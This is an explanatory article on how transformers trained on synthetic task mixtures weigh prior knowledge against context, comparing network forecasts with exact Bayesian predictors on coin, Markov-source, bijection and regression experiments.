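# How transformers trained on mixtures of synthetic tasks weigh prior knowledge against context

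## What it means to weigh a prior against the context

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of words or, in the experiments that follow, coin tosses, numbers and symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, which then stay fixed, but the predictions still adapt to the current sequence. For example, a page of French makes further French more probable. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each prediction thus combines the regularities learned in training with the evidence in the current sequence, which is called the context.

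Bayesian statistics gives an exact rule for combining prior knowledge and context if we know how the sequences were generated. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that nobody knows this for ordinary text, so there is no true answer to compare the network's uncertainty with. Experimenters therefore train small transformers on artificial sequences that they generate by a process they fully control.

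### Tasks, sequences and the Bayesian forecast

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a loop. Each iteration clears the context, draws a task at random, generates a sequence from that task, and changes the weights slightly to predict the sequence better. A task here is the hidden rule behind one sequence, such as the bias of a coin, the weight vector of a linear function, or the transition matrix of a Markov chain (a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). In the coin example, the network receives the tosses but not the bias, and the next sequence may come from another coin. So the weights can usefully store only what the sequences have in common, namely how tasks are distributed and how a task produces data.

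Log loss, also called cross-entropy, measures prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a token given probability 1/8 has a loss of three bits.

Four terms recur throughout. The *prior* is the distribution of tasks before any token has appeared. The *likelihood* is the probability that a particular task would produce the observed context. The *posterior* is the distribution of tasks given the context, and Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying prior and likelihood and rescaling the products so that they sum to one. The *posterior predictive* is the Bayesian forecast, in which each task's prediction counts in proportion to that task's posterior probability:

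posterior(task | context) ∝ prior(task) × likelihood(context | task)

p(next | context) = sum over tasks of posterior(task | context) × p(next | task, context)

For a continuous range of tasks an integral replaces the sum.

Nothing in the training loop mentions Bayes' rule, and yet the loop pushes the network towards this forecast. To see why, fix one context *c* and consider all the training sequences that begin with it. The tasks behind those sequences follow the posterior, so the next token *y* follows the posterior predictive p(y | c). If the network outputs probabilities q(y | c), its expected loss splits into two parts:

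−Σ p(y|c) log q(y|c) = −Σ p(y|c) log p(y|c) + Σ p(y|c) log [ p(y|c) / q(y|c) ]

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which does not depend on *q*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible output for every context is therefore the posterior predictive.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) used this result to train networks on artificial datasets as a fast substitute for conventional Bayesian computation. Regression experiments often score a single predicted number by its squared error, rather than a whole distribution. The best output is then the posterior mean, as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains.

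The argument shows which forecast minimizes the loss, but not whether a given network learns it. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the argument holds for any architecture. This generality is also a weakness, because a particular network may be too small to represent the forecast, or training may stop before reaching it. The prior in the argument is the one that generated the training sequences, which matters a great deal when those sequences come from only a few tasks.

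### The coin, worked through

Let the task be a coin's probability of heads, θ, and let the prior be a Beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). A large *a* favours heads, a large *b* favours tails, and *a* = *b* = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every bias is equally plausible. Suppose *n* tosses bring *h* heads. The likelihood is θ^h × (1−θ)^(n−h). Multiplying it by the prior merely adds exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with *a* + *h* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *h* in place of *b*. Its mean is the forecast for the next toss:

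P(heads next) = (a + h) / (a + b + n)

The same number can be written as a weighted average:

P(heads next) = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × a/(a + b) + n/(a + b + n) × h/n

Here a/(a + b) is the prior mean and h/n is the observed frequency. The prior mean is multiplied by the prior weight, (a + b)/(a + b + n). The parameters *a* and *b* act as pseudo-counts, as if someone had tossed *a* heads and *b* tails before the experiment. The note *Posterior mean* (2026) therefore calls *a* + *b* an effective sample size.

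Under the uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The prior weight is 2/(n + 2), so it is one half after 2 tosses and one tenth after 18. If all 18 tosses are heads, the forecast for another head is 0.95, because the observed frequency of 1 gets nine tenths of the weight and the prior mean of 0.5 gets one tenth.

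A stronger prior loses weight more slowly as data accumulate. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, estimates, as an example, the share of films that pass a simple test of how they portray women. An optimist starts from a Beta(14, 1) prior, with mean 14/15. After 13 films, of which 6 pass, the prior weight is still 0.54 and the estimate is 0.71. After 99 films, of which 46 pass, the weight has dropped to 0.13 and the estimate to 0.53. With a uniform prior, the weight would have dropped to 0.13 after the first 13 films.

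In this family, the prior weight depends on the number of tosses, not their outcomes. A surprising run of heads changes the forecast but doesn't make the prior weight fall faster. The same holds for a source with *d* symbols and a uniform prior over all their possible frequencies. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) derives the forecast (count + 1)/(n + d) for each symbol after n observations. The prior weight is therefore d/(n + d), which falls to one half after eight observations when there are eight symbols.

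### Two priors for one network

Many experiments use a limited number of tasks. The experimenters draw, say, 64 coin biases from the uniform distribution once and generate every training sequence from one of those 64 coins. The 64 coins are the task pool, and their number is the task diversity. This gives two candidate priors, the 64 biases in the pool and the uniform distribution they came from.

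Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define two reference predictors. The *memorizing predictor* computes the posterior predictive with a prior that covers only the tasks in the pool, and the *generalizing predictor* uses the wider distribution as its prior. Both are fully Bayesian and use the whole context. For coins, the generalizing predictor is Laplace's rule. (The corresponding formula in their appendix, for urns with several types of ball, omits the number of types from the denominator, which is needed for the probabilities to sum to one.) After h heads in n flips, the memorizing predictor averages the biases of the coins in the pool, weighting each bias θ in proportion to θ^h × (1−θ)^(n−h).

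An example with a tiny pool shows how far apart the two can be. The training pool has three equally common coins, with biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the test coin is a new one that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Context | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor | Prior weight in the generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 14 heads in 20 tosses | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
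| 140 heads in 200 tosses | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

After 20 tosses, the memorizing predictor puts about 80% of its posterior on the 0.5 coin and 19% on the 0.9 coin. After 200, it puts almost all of its posterior on the 0.5 coin, the least bad fit of the three, so the additional tosses have moved its forecast away from the observed frequency.

Calling such a forecast "prior-dominated" confuses how much a given prior counts after *n* observations with which prior the network acts on. In the last row, the starting odds between the three coins have almost no effect. The forecast would still be 0.50 if the 0.9 coin had been a hundred times as common in training as either of the others. But a prior that covers only those three coins gives a bias of 0.7 zero probability, and no amount of data can raise it. A network that forecasts 0.50 here may therefore be weighing the context well but choosing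 among the wrong tasks.

Task diversity mainly changes the answer to the second question. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with urns, linear regression and classification, networks trained on few tasks predict much like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many predict much like the generalizing one. In linear regression, this change is known as a threshold. More diversity changes the set of tasks that the network uses the evidence to choose from, but does not necessarily make the network more responsive to evidence in general.

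The training sequences do come from the pool, so by the cross-entropy argument the memorizing predictor minimizes training loss. A network that behaves like the generalizing predictor therefore has a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor, and some researchers have called such behaviour non-Bayesian for this reason. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, since the generalizing predictor is optimal for the wider distribution. That seems right, but if any prior is allowed, calling a network Bayesian rules out very little. The comparison with the two predictors is informative only because the experimenters fix both priors before they look at the network.

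The two reference forecasts also converge as the pool grows. A thousand coins with uniformly drawn biases cover the interval so densely that the forecasts nearly agree on contexts of ordinary length, and it then hardly matters which one the network follows. For weight vectors in many dimensions, the pool has to be far larger before this happens.

### Measuring how close a network comes

The most direct way to compare the network with a reference predictor is to compute the KL divergence between their forecasts on the same context. This measures the average extra loss from using one forecast when outcomes follow the other. If a coin's true bias is 0.7, a predictor that forecasts 0.5 has an average loss 0.12 bits per toss higher than one that forecasts 0.7, and this difference is the KL divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, so some papers average its two directions.

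A predictor's regret is how much worse it performs than a predictor that is given the true task. Even the best Bayesian forecast has regret, because the task is still uncertain early in a sequence. Feder and Urbanke subtract the Bayesian predictor's regret from the transformer's and call the difference the gap to Bayes. When the test tasks are drawn from the training prior, this gap equals the expected KL divergence between the two forecasts, so it cannot be negative. The gap can be negative on a hand-picked task, because a predictor with a mistaken prior may happen to suit that task better.

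Regret also measures how much a prior helps. With *D* equally likely tasks in the pool, the memorizing predictor gives any sequence at least 1/*D* of the probability that its true task gives it. Its total regret on a pool task is therefore at most log₂ *D* bits, however long the sequence. For 1,024 coins, that limit is 10 bits. The generalizing predictor's total regret on a coin grows without limit, by roughly half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. This is why memorizing helps on the training tasks, and why its advantage shrinks as the pool gets larger.

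Some experiments measure predictive entropy, −Σ q log q, which is the spread of a single forecast. A 50:50 forecast has an entropy of one bit, and a certain forecast has an entropy of zero. Agarwal and colleagues compare the network's entropy with the exact Bayesian value at every position in the sequence to test whether confidence grows at the right rate. Matching entropy is necessary but not sufficient for matching the Bayesian forecast, because forecasts of 70% heads and 70% tails have the same entropy, so they also check KL divergence.

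To place a network between the two references, Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance. Write d(N, G) for the distance between the network's predictions and those of the generalizing predictor, d(N, M) for the distance to the memorizing predictor, and d(G, M) for the distance between the references. Then

relative distance = ½ × ( 1 + [ d(N, G) − d(N, M) ] / d(G, M) )

A network identical to the generalizing predictor scores 0, and one identical to the memorizing predictor scores 1. The measure assumes that the network lies on a line between the two. When it does not, the formula can give values below 0 or above 1, which Wurgaft and colleagues clip to 0 or 1. A network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so interpreting the score also requires the absolute distances.

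All these measures work on predictions, and different posteriors can yield the same prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, partly avoid this problem by having the network continue a sequence many times. For a coin, each long continuation has a frequency of heads, and the distribution of those frequencies approximates the posterior implied by the network's predictions. Starting from an empty context gives the implied prior. They trained a network on coins with uniformly distributed biases and gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads. The recovered distribution closely tracked the correct posterior, Beta(6, 28). They also used this method to find the shift from the memorizing to the generalizing prior as task diversity rises, so the evidence for that shift doesn't rest only on comparing forecasts.

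Even a recovered posterior describes only a network's behaviour. Feder and Urbanke warn that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior internally. Settling that question requires examining the network's internal computations.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the *residual stream*. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

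*Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head scores how well each position up to the current one matches a query computed from the current position, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and read out what followed it.

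In the coin example, a head that attends equally to all *n* tosses can compute the frequency h/n. The weight on the prior depends on *n*, but the frequency alone does not determine *n*, so the network has to obtain it in some other way.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention selects and accumulates the relevant counts, while the MLP learns the map from counts to forecast.

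*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps that remain before the output. The first, *layer normalization*, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. Because of the division, a component that adds a large vector in one direction makes everything else in the stream come out smaller. In the second step, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or *logit*, per possible token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. With two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the first token gets a probability of 0.88. Halving both logits lowers this to 0.73, so the first token is still the more likely one, but with less confidence.

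In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum, with a task's log posterior equal, up to a constant, to its log prior plus one log-likelihood term for each token so far. A softmax over these sums across tasks gives the posterior probabilities. A network that keeps the sums in its residual stream would need only addition to take in new evidence.

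## Coins and other sources with a known prior

Feder and Urbanke tested the effect of a prior by training two small two-layer transformers that differed only in their priors, then testing both on the same sequences of coin tosses. They trained one on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and the other on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each network was trained on 1.28 million sequences of 257 tosses, with a new coin drawn for every sequence. The only candidate prior for each network is the one that generated its training data, and the Bayesian reference predictor uses that same prior.

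On test sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the two-coin network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the uniform network's. The two exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits on the same sequences. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

A rough calculation gives almost the same number. With two equally likely coins, the log₂ *D* limit on total regret is one bit. The two-coin predictor's regret comes very close to that limit, because after a few dozen tosses the wrong coin has almost no posterior probability left. For an unknown bias θ, a formula that Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron published in 1990 approximates the total regret after *n* tosses:

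total regret ≈ ½ log₂( n / 2πe ) + log₂( √I(θ) / p(θ) )

Here p(θ) is the prior density, which is 1 for the uniform prior, and I(θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well one toss distinguishes neighbouring biases. With *n* = 257 and θ = 0.2, the two terms are 1.96 and 1.32 bits, or 3.28 together. Subtracting the one bit leaves 2.28. (The experiment does not score the first toss, but both predictors forecast 0.5 for it, so the omission cancels.)

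### How fast confidence should grow

Under the two-coin prior, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. The forecast is therefore

odds = 4^(heads − tails),  P(heads next) = 0.2 + 0.6 × odds / (1 + odds)

After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the odds are 16 to 1 and the forecast is 0.765. Laplace's rule gives 0.667 for the same tosses, and each forecast is correct under its own prior.

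The two predictors also gain confidence at different rates. If the coin really has a bias of 0.8, the logarithm of the odds rises by 1.2 bits per toss on average, so ten tosses typically bring odds of about 4,000 to 1, and the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially. With an unknown bias, a slightly different bias always fits almost as well. After n tosses, the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks only like 1/n, and the expected regret on the next toss is about 0.72/n bits. Summed over all the tosses, this gives the uniform prior's regret of half a bit per doubling of the number of tosses. After 256 tosses of a coin with bias 0.4, the exact regret is 0.00279 bits, and Feder and Urbanke's uniform network came within about 0.00001 bits of it.

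So how fast confidence should grow with evidence depends on the prior. A dozen observations are enough to justify near-certainty when the prior contains a few well-separated possibilities, but not when it covers a continuum.

The two-coin predictor's fast-growing confidence leads to bad forecasts when its prior is wrong. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100. The predictor then favors the heads-biased coin by 256 to 1 and gives the next toss a 0.80 probability of heads, while Laplace's rule gives 0.52. Heads and tails differ by at least four in about three-quarters of 100-toss runs of a fair coin, and each such imbalance makes the two-coin predictor almost certain of one of two wrong answers. The problem gets worse with more tosses because the typical imbalance grows.

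Feder and Urbanke tested both networks outside the two-coin prior, once with a coin of bias 0.4 and twice with a coin whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through. The table gives the regret, in bits, on the next toss after 256 tosses.

| Test coin | Two-coin Bayes | Two-coin network | Uniform Bayes | Uniform network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
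| 0.2 for 64 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.280 | 0.276 |

In the last row, the first 128 tosses move the log-odds about 154 bits towards the 0.2 coin, and the next 128 only bring them back to even on average. The two-coin predictor is then nearly certain of one coin, but about half the time it is the wrong one, which adds 1.2 bits to its loss. The uniform predictor has averaged the two halves and forecasts about 0.5. In the middle row, the two-coin predictor has recovered completely, whereas the uniform predictor still counts the 64 old tosses and forecasts about 0.65. A strong prior therefore delays adaptation for a long time but then allows a full recovery.

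The two-coin network departs noticeably from exact Bayes in these tests. With 128 old tosses, its regret at toss 228 was 0.17 bits *lower* than the Bayesian predictor's. By then the sequence contains nearly as many heads as tails, which almost never happens in 228 tosses of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin. Such sequences are therefore almost absent from training, so training barely constrains the network's forecasts on them.

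Placing well-chosen tosses in front of the sequence can't give the uniform network the two-coin prior. Genewein and colleagues explain that any sequence of tosses turns a uniform prior into a Beta distribution with a single peak, while the two-coin prior has two. They trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and searched for the best prefix of six positions, including prefixes made of arbitrary vectors that don't correspond to tosses. A prefix of such vectors made the network optimal for a single coin of bias 0.2, but no prefix made it optimal for the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Lengthening the prefix to 25 positions didn't help, but training the weights further on two-coin sequences did. Context can therefore select among the possibilities that a prior allows, but it can't replace that prior with an arbitrary one.

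### Sources with shared structure

Predicting a coin requires only the counts of heads and tails. Most of Feder and Urbanke's other sources are Markov chains with up to 64 symbols, where each symbol has its own row in the transition matrix, which gives the distribution of the next symbol. A predictor that learned all 64 rows separately would need a very long context. The sources therefore have structure that links the rows, and the question is whether the network uses it.

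In the *product source*, each token represents a pair of coordinates that follow independent Markov chains. Each coordinate has eight possible values, so the two 8×8 transition matrices have 112 free parameters in total, compared with 4,032 for a single 64×64 matrix. When a fixed table maps pairs to tokens, a two-layer network learns to use this factorization, and after 1,024 tokens its predictions are within 0.01 bits of Bayes-optimal.

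In a harder version, each sequence has a new table that assigns 16 tokens to the 2×8 pairs, so the network must infer from the context which tokens belong together. There are 259,459,200 essentially different tables. Exact Bayes sums over all of them, and by the log₂ *D* bound its total loss is at most 27.95 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the table. Over 1,024 predictions, the excess was 27.5 bits. The two-layer networks barely discovered the structure. Their regret after 1,024 tokens was 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two training runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with four times the training data reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 of exact Bayes.

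In the *shared-base source*, all 64 rows are distorted copies of one unknown list of token frequencies, the base law, so transitions out of one token give information about transitions out of all the others. The depth, which is unrelated to the network's layers, sets how strongly each row deviates from the base law. At depth 0 all rows are identical, and at greater depths each row concentrates on its own small set of tokens. Gaps after 64 tokens were as large as 0.22 bits with two layers, but fell below 0.007 bits with eight layers and more training.

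Feder and Urbanke also pooled three families in equal proportions, so that the hidden task included the family: the product source with a fixed table, the shared-base source, and a control with a uniform base law, whose rows share only the depth. The Bayesian forecast averages the three families' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Not knowing the family adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the loss over a whole sequence. Over the first four predictions, this added loss is 0.18 bits for exact Bayes and 0.21 for the two-layer networks. Using four layers instead of two reduced the gap between the networks and exact Bayes at the fourth token from about 0.02 bits to 0.005 in one run and 0.003 in the other.

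Here even unlimited data may not show which family produced it. Above depth 0, both the shared-base family and the uniform-base control can produce any transition matrix with positive entries, so even given the exact matrix, a well-calibrated network should still assign some probability to each family.

### Four tests of the Bayesian account

A network might match Bayesian inference on familiar sequences while doing something quite different. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how exact Bayesian inference behaves in four more revealing situations and measured whether the networks gained or lost by the same amounts.

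For the mismatch test they scrambled the 64 labels of a product source. A predictor that keeps decoding labels with the training table now treats two dependent coordinates as independent. However long the context, its regret levels off near

H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′,V′|U,V)

where *U* and *V* are the decoded coordinates of the current token, *U*′ and *V*′ those of the next, and *H* is the conditional entropy. The expression measures the predictive information that no pair of independent chains can capture.

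The change test replaces one or both transition matrices after 256 tokens. The unseen-token test uses positions where the current token appears for the first time. The context contains no direct evidence of what follows that token, so any advantage over a uniform forecast must come from the other rows. The copying test compares a network trained on normal sequences with one trained on sequences in which every token after the first was shuffled. The second network can learn token frequencies but not which tokens tend to follow which, so the difference between the two networks' losses on normal sequences measures how much token order helps prediction. The Bayesian version of this test compares exact Bayes with a predictor that uses only frequencies.

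| Test | Quantity, in bits | Exact Bayes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels, depth 1 | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Scrambled labels, depth 4 | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Both matrices replaced, depth 4 | Extra regret after 1,024 tokens | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Unseen token, shared base, depth 1 | Gain over a uniform forecast at 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
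| Unseen token, uniform base | Gain over a uniform forecast at 64 tokens | 0 | about 0 |
| Copying, shared base, depth 3 | Gain from token order at 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The long-run limits for the scrambled labels are 0.966 and 2.237 bits, calculated from the test sources without running any predictor. At depth 0, order carries no information, so looking for it slightly hurts prediction, and both the Bayesian predictor and the network have negative gains.

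I find the mismatch test the most impressive of these results, because the network has to fail by a particular amount. The change test is weaker than its presentation suggests. Feder and Urbanke list 0.345 bits as the predicted value and 0.350 as the measured one, but 0.345 is twice the network's own extra regret when only one matrix changes. Exact Bayesian prediction accounts only for the factor of two, and they acknowledge that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and alike would also show this doubling. Comparing the measured value with the Bayesian value of 0.355 is a more demanding test, and the network does well on it too.

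The slow recovery after a change comes from the training prior, in which sources never change. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) trained networks on sources that change midway and found that the networks closely approximated the Bayes-optimal predictor for such sources.

### Where the gap is largest

The remaining errors are largest at intermediate context lengths. With the fixed table, the two-layer network's gap peaks at 0.124 bits after 32 tokens. With a new table for each sequence, the eight-layer networks' gap is 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens and about 0.002 after 1,024.

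Feder and Urbanke attribute this to the function that maps counts to a forecast. Early in a sequence the function is almost constant because the prior dominates, and late in a sequence it nearly reproduces the observed frequencies. In between, it is most curved and hardest to approximate. With changing tables, for instance, 256 tokens are enough to make some tables much more probable than others but not to single one out, so the average over tables matters most at that length. They say the measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. If it is right, a network can be accurate on very short and very long contexts but least accurate in between, where prior and context both matter, so testing only the extremes would miss the problem.

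More training removes the gap only if the network is deep enough. Quadrupling the training of a two-layer network on the changing tables lowered its final gap from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network lowered that network's gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger claim that small transformers perform exact Bayesian inference. They test it on tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, which have a known posterior and far too many possible hidden rules for a network to memorize.

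In the *bijection task*, the hidden rule pairs each of *V* = 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible rules. The context lists some of the pairs, and the network predicts the output for a new input. At the *k*th prediction, V − k + 1 outputs are still unused and equally probable, so the correct entropy is log₂(V − k + 1). It falls in steps from 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 1 bit at the nineteenth. The first pair removes only 0.07 bits, and going from three unused outputs to two removes 0.58, but Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly describe each step as one bit. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives the correct step size. The network's entropy differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

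The *hidden Markov task* has a different kind of unknown. A source moves among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. A header at the start of the sequence encodes the transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to infer only the current state. The exact method, known as the forward algorithm, updates the probability of each state *s* with every new symbol *o*:

new belief(s) ∝ P(o | s) × sum over s′ of P(s | s′) × old belief(s′)

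The hidden quantity keeps changing, unlike a coin's bias, so certainty about it can fall as well as rise. The average entropy error was 0.000075 bits within the training length of 20 symbols.

On longer sequences the error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues note that it grows smoothly, with no jump at position 20, and infer that the network has learned a recursive procedure that works at any position. That is plausible, but the error at 50 symbols is almost 400 times the error at the training length, so the procedure is hard to call exact. Their variant without attention in the top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length, 0.56 at 30 symbols and 1.79 at 50. A computation can therefore match closely within the training length and still fail just beyond it.

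*Universal priors* (2026) reports that on inputs longer than those in training, its pretrained transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that raises the likelihood to a power α. Each observation then counts as α observations, so the network revises its forecast in the right direction, but too quickly if α is above 1 and too slowly if α is below 1.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared architectures, including an LSTM, Mamba and an MLP. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that compresses earlier input into a state of fixed size. Mamba is a newer, related model whose state updates depend more flexibly on the input. The MLP received the whole context at once, without attention or recurrence. Agarwal and colleagues also added a recall task, in which the network is given pairs of symbols and must later produce the partner of one of them.

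| Architecture | Bijection, entropy error in bits | Hidden Markov, entropy error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

They conclude that inference has separable components: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief through a changing state, and retrieving items by content. The LSTM's results support this, since it succeeds only where a list of used outputs is enough. The evidence for ranking Mamba above the transformer on the hidden Markov task is weaker. The transformer in this comparison has about 2.7 million parameters and an error of 0.049 bits, while the one with an error of 0.000075 bits is almost the same size, at 2.68 million parameters. If the choice of set-up can change the transformer's error 650-fold, a twofold difference between Mamba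 and the transformer is weak evidence that one architecture is better.

### What matching entropy can show

Agarwal and colleagues argue that entropy, though not a reliable diagnostic in general, is reliable for their tasks because of how the tasks are structured. Their bijection task is a counterexample. When three outputs are left, the correct entropy is log₂ 3, but a network that spread its probability evenly over three outputs already used would have the same entropy and be wrong every time. Entropy alone can't rule out this behaviour, although training on log loss makes it very unlikely.

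The KL divergences they report are better evidence. They average 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.00011 nats in the hidden Markov task (a nat is 1.44 bits). Both are small, but the hidden Markov figure is inconsistent with the total variation distance of 0.018 listed beside it. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, and by Pinsker's inequality a mean divergence of 0.00011 nats allows a mean total variation of at most 0.007. At least one of the two figures must be mistaken or measure something else. In a further task, linear regression with three weights, the divergence was 0.034 nats, some 300 times the hidden Markov figure. The bijection error of 0.003 bits is also thousands of times larger than the rounding noise of single-precision arithmetic, not below it as the paper states. The evidence doesn't support the word "exact",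 but it does support a close approximation on sequences like those in training, which is still an interesting result.

In the bijection task, the Bayesian forecast gives every unused output the same probability. There are too many possible rules to memorize, but a network can compute this forecast without representing any of them. The same is true of coins, where Laplace's rule needs only two counts, so using a simple computation does not make the forecasts less Bayesian. Agarwal and colleagues say that their claim concerns the function from inputs to outputs. But because such a simple computation is enough to produce the staircase, the staircase is poor evidence that the network eliminates hypotheses internally.

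Different priors can also yield nearly the same forecast when the context is short. Before the first toss, the two-coin predictor and the uniform predictor both forecast 0.5. After one head they forecast 0.68 and 0.67, and their forecasts clearly separate only after more tosses. The most informative contexts are therefore those where different priors give different forecasts.

Dalal and colleagues found that a network can follow the staircase and still miss the Bayesian forecast. They mixed arbitrary bijections with rotations, which shift every symbol by the same amount, so the network also had to choose between a complex and a simple family. When they relabeled the symbols in every sequence and gave the new order in a header, the network learned to exclude used outputs but never learned to exploit the rotations. Its average entropy error was 1.28 bits, and enlarging it from 2.8 million to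 316 million parameters reduced the error only to 1.17 bits.

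## Mixtures of task families

In the bijection experiments with rotations, the network had to infer what kind of rule lay behind a sequence as well as the rule itself. A task family is a set of tasks with its own prior, such as all linear functions with Gaussian weights. When training mixes several families, each sequence starts with the random choice of a family and then of a task from that family. Bayes' rule now works on two levels:

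p(family | context) ∝ prior(family) × p(context | family)

p(next | context) = sum over families of p(family | context) × p(next | context, family)

The last factor is the posterior predictive within one family. The new quantity is p(context | family), the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the family's tasks, weighted by their prior. A family therefore has a high marginal likelihood if its tasks fit the context well on average, and one task that fits very well among many that fit badly raises it only a little.

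In an early test, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023, *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*) trained a transformer on linear functions with ten weights. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine followed a standard normal distribution in both. They collected the transformer's predictions for 20 inputs and solved the resulting equations for the function weights those predictions implied. At every context length, these weights almost matched those of the exact two-level predictor. Before any example, that predictor uses a first weight of 0, which occurs in neither family. The first example then adds 2.6 nats on average to the log-odds of the true family.

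Panwar and colleagues conclude that a transformer needs no separate step to recognize the family before solving the task, because the weighted average does both at once. But as with the bijection staircase, we can't tell from matching predictions how the network computes them.

### Reweighting and shifting

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives the two-level posterior for linear regression when each family is a Gaussian cluster of tasks. The tasks in cluster *m* scatter around a centre w_m with standard deviation σ_w, and the labels have noise with standard deviation σ_y. Each cluster also has its own typical inputs, so the inputs alone are evidence about which cluster a task came from.

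With this prior, the posterior is again a set of Gaussian clusters. The context *reweights* the clusters, making some more probable and others less, and it *shifts* each centre towards the data. The shifted centre is

w̃_m = (I + δ Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ (w_m + δ Σ x y),  δ = σ_w² / σ_y²

where *I* is the identity matrix and the sums run over the examples. To predict a label, the Bayesian predictor averages the shifted centres, using the new cluster probabilities, and applies the resulting weight vector to the new input.

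The simplest case has one weight and inputs that all equal 1, so the task is an unknown number observed with noise. If the *k* labels average ȳ and the clusters start out equally probable, then

shifted centre = (w_m + kδȳ) / (1 + kδ)

log-odds of cluster *a* over *b* = [ (ȳ − w_b)² − (ȳ − w_a)² ] / [ 2(σ_w² + σ_y²/k) ]

The centre thus carries as much weight as 1/δ observations. Suppose the centres are −1 and +1, with σ_w = 0.25 and σ_y = 1, the noise levels in Lin and Lee's main example. The true number is 0.6, and so is the average of the labels.

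| Examples | Probability of the +1 cluster | Its shifted centre | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 64 | above 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 256 | above 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

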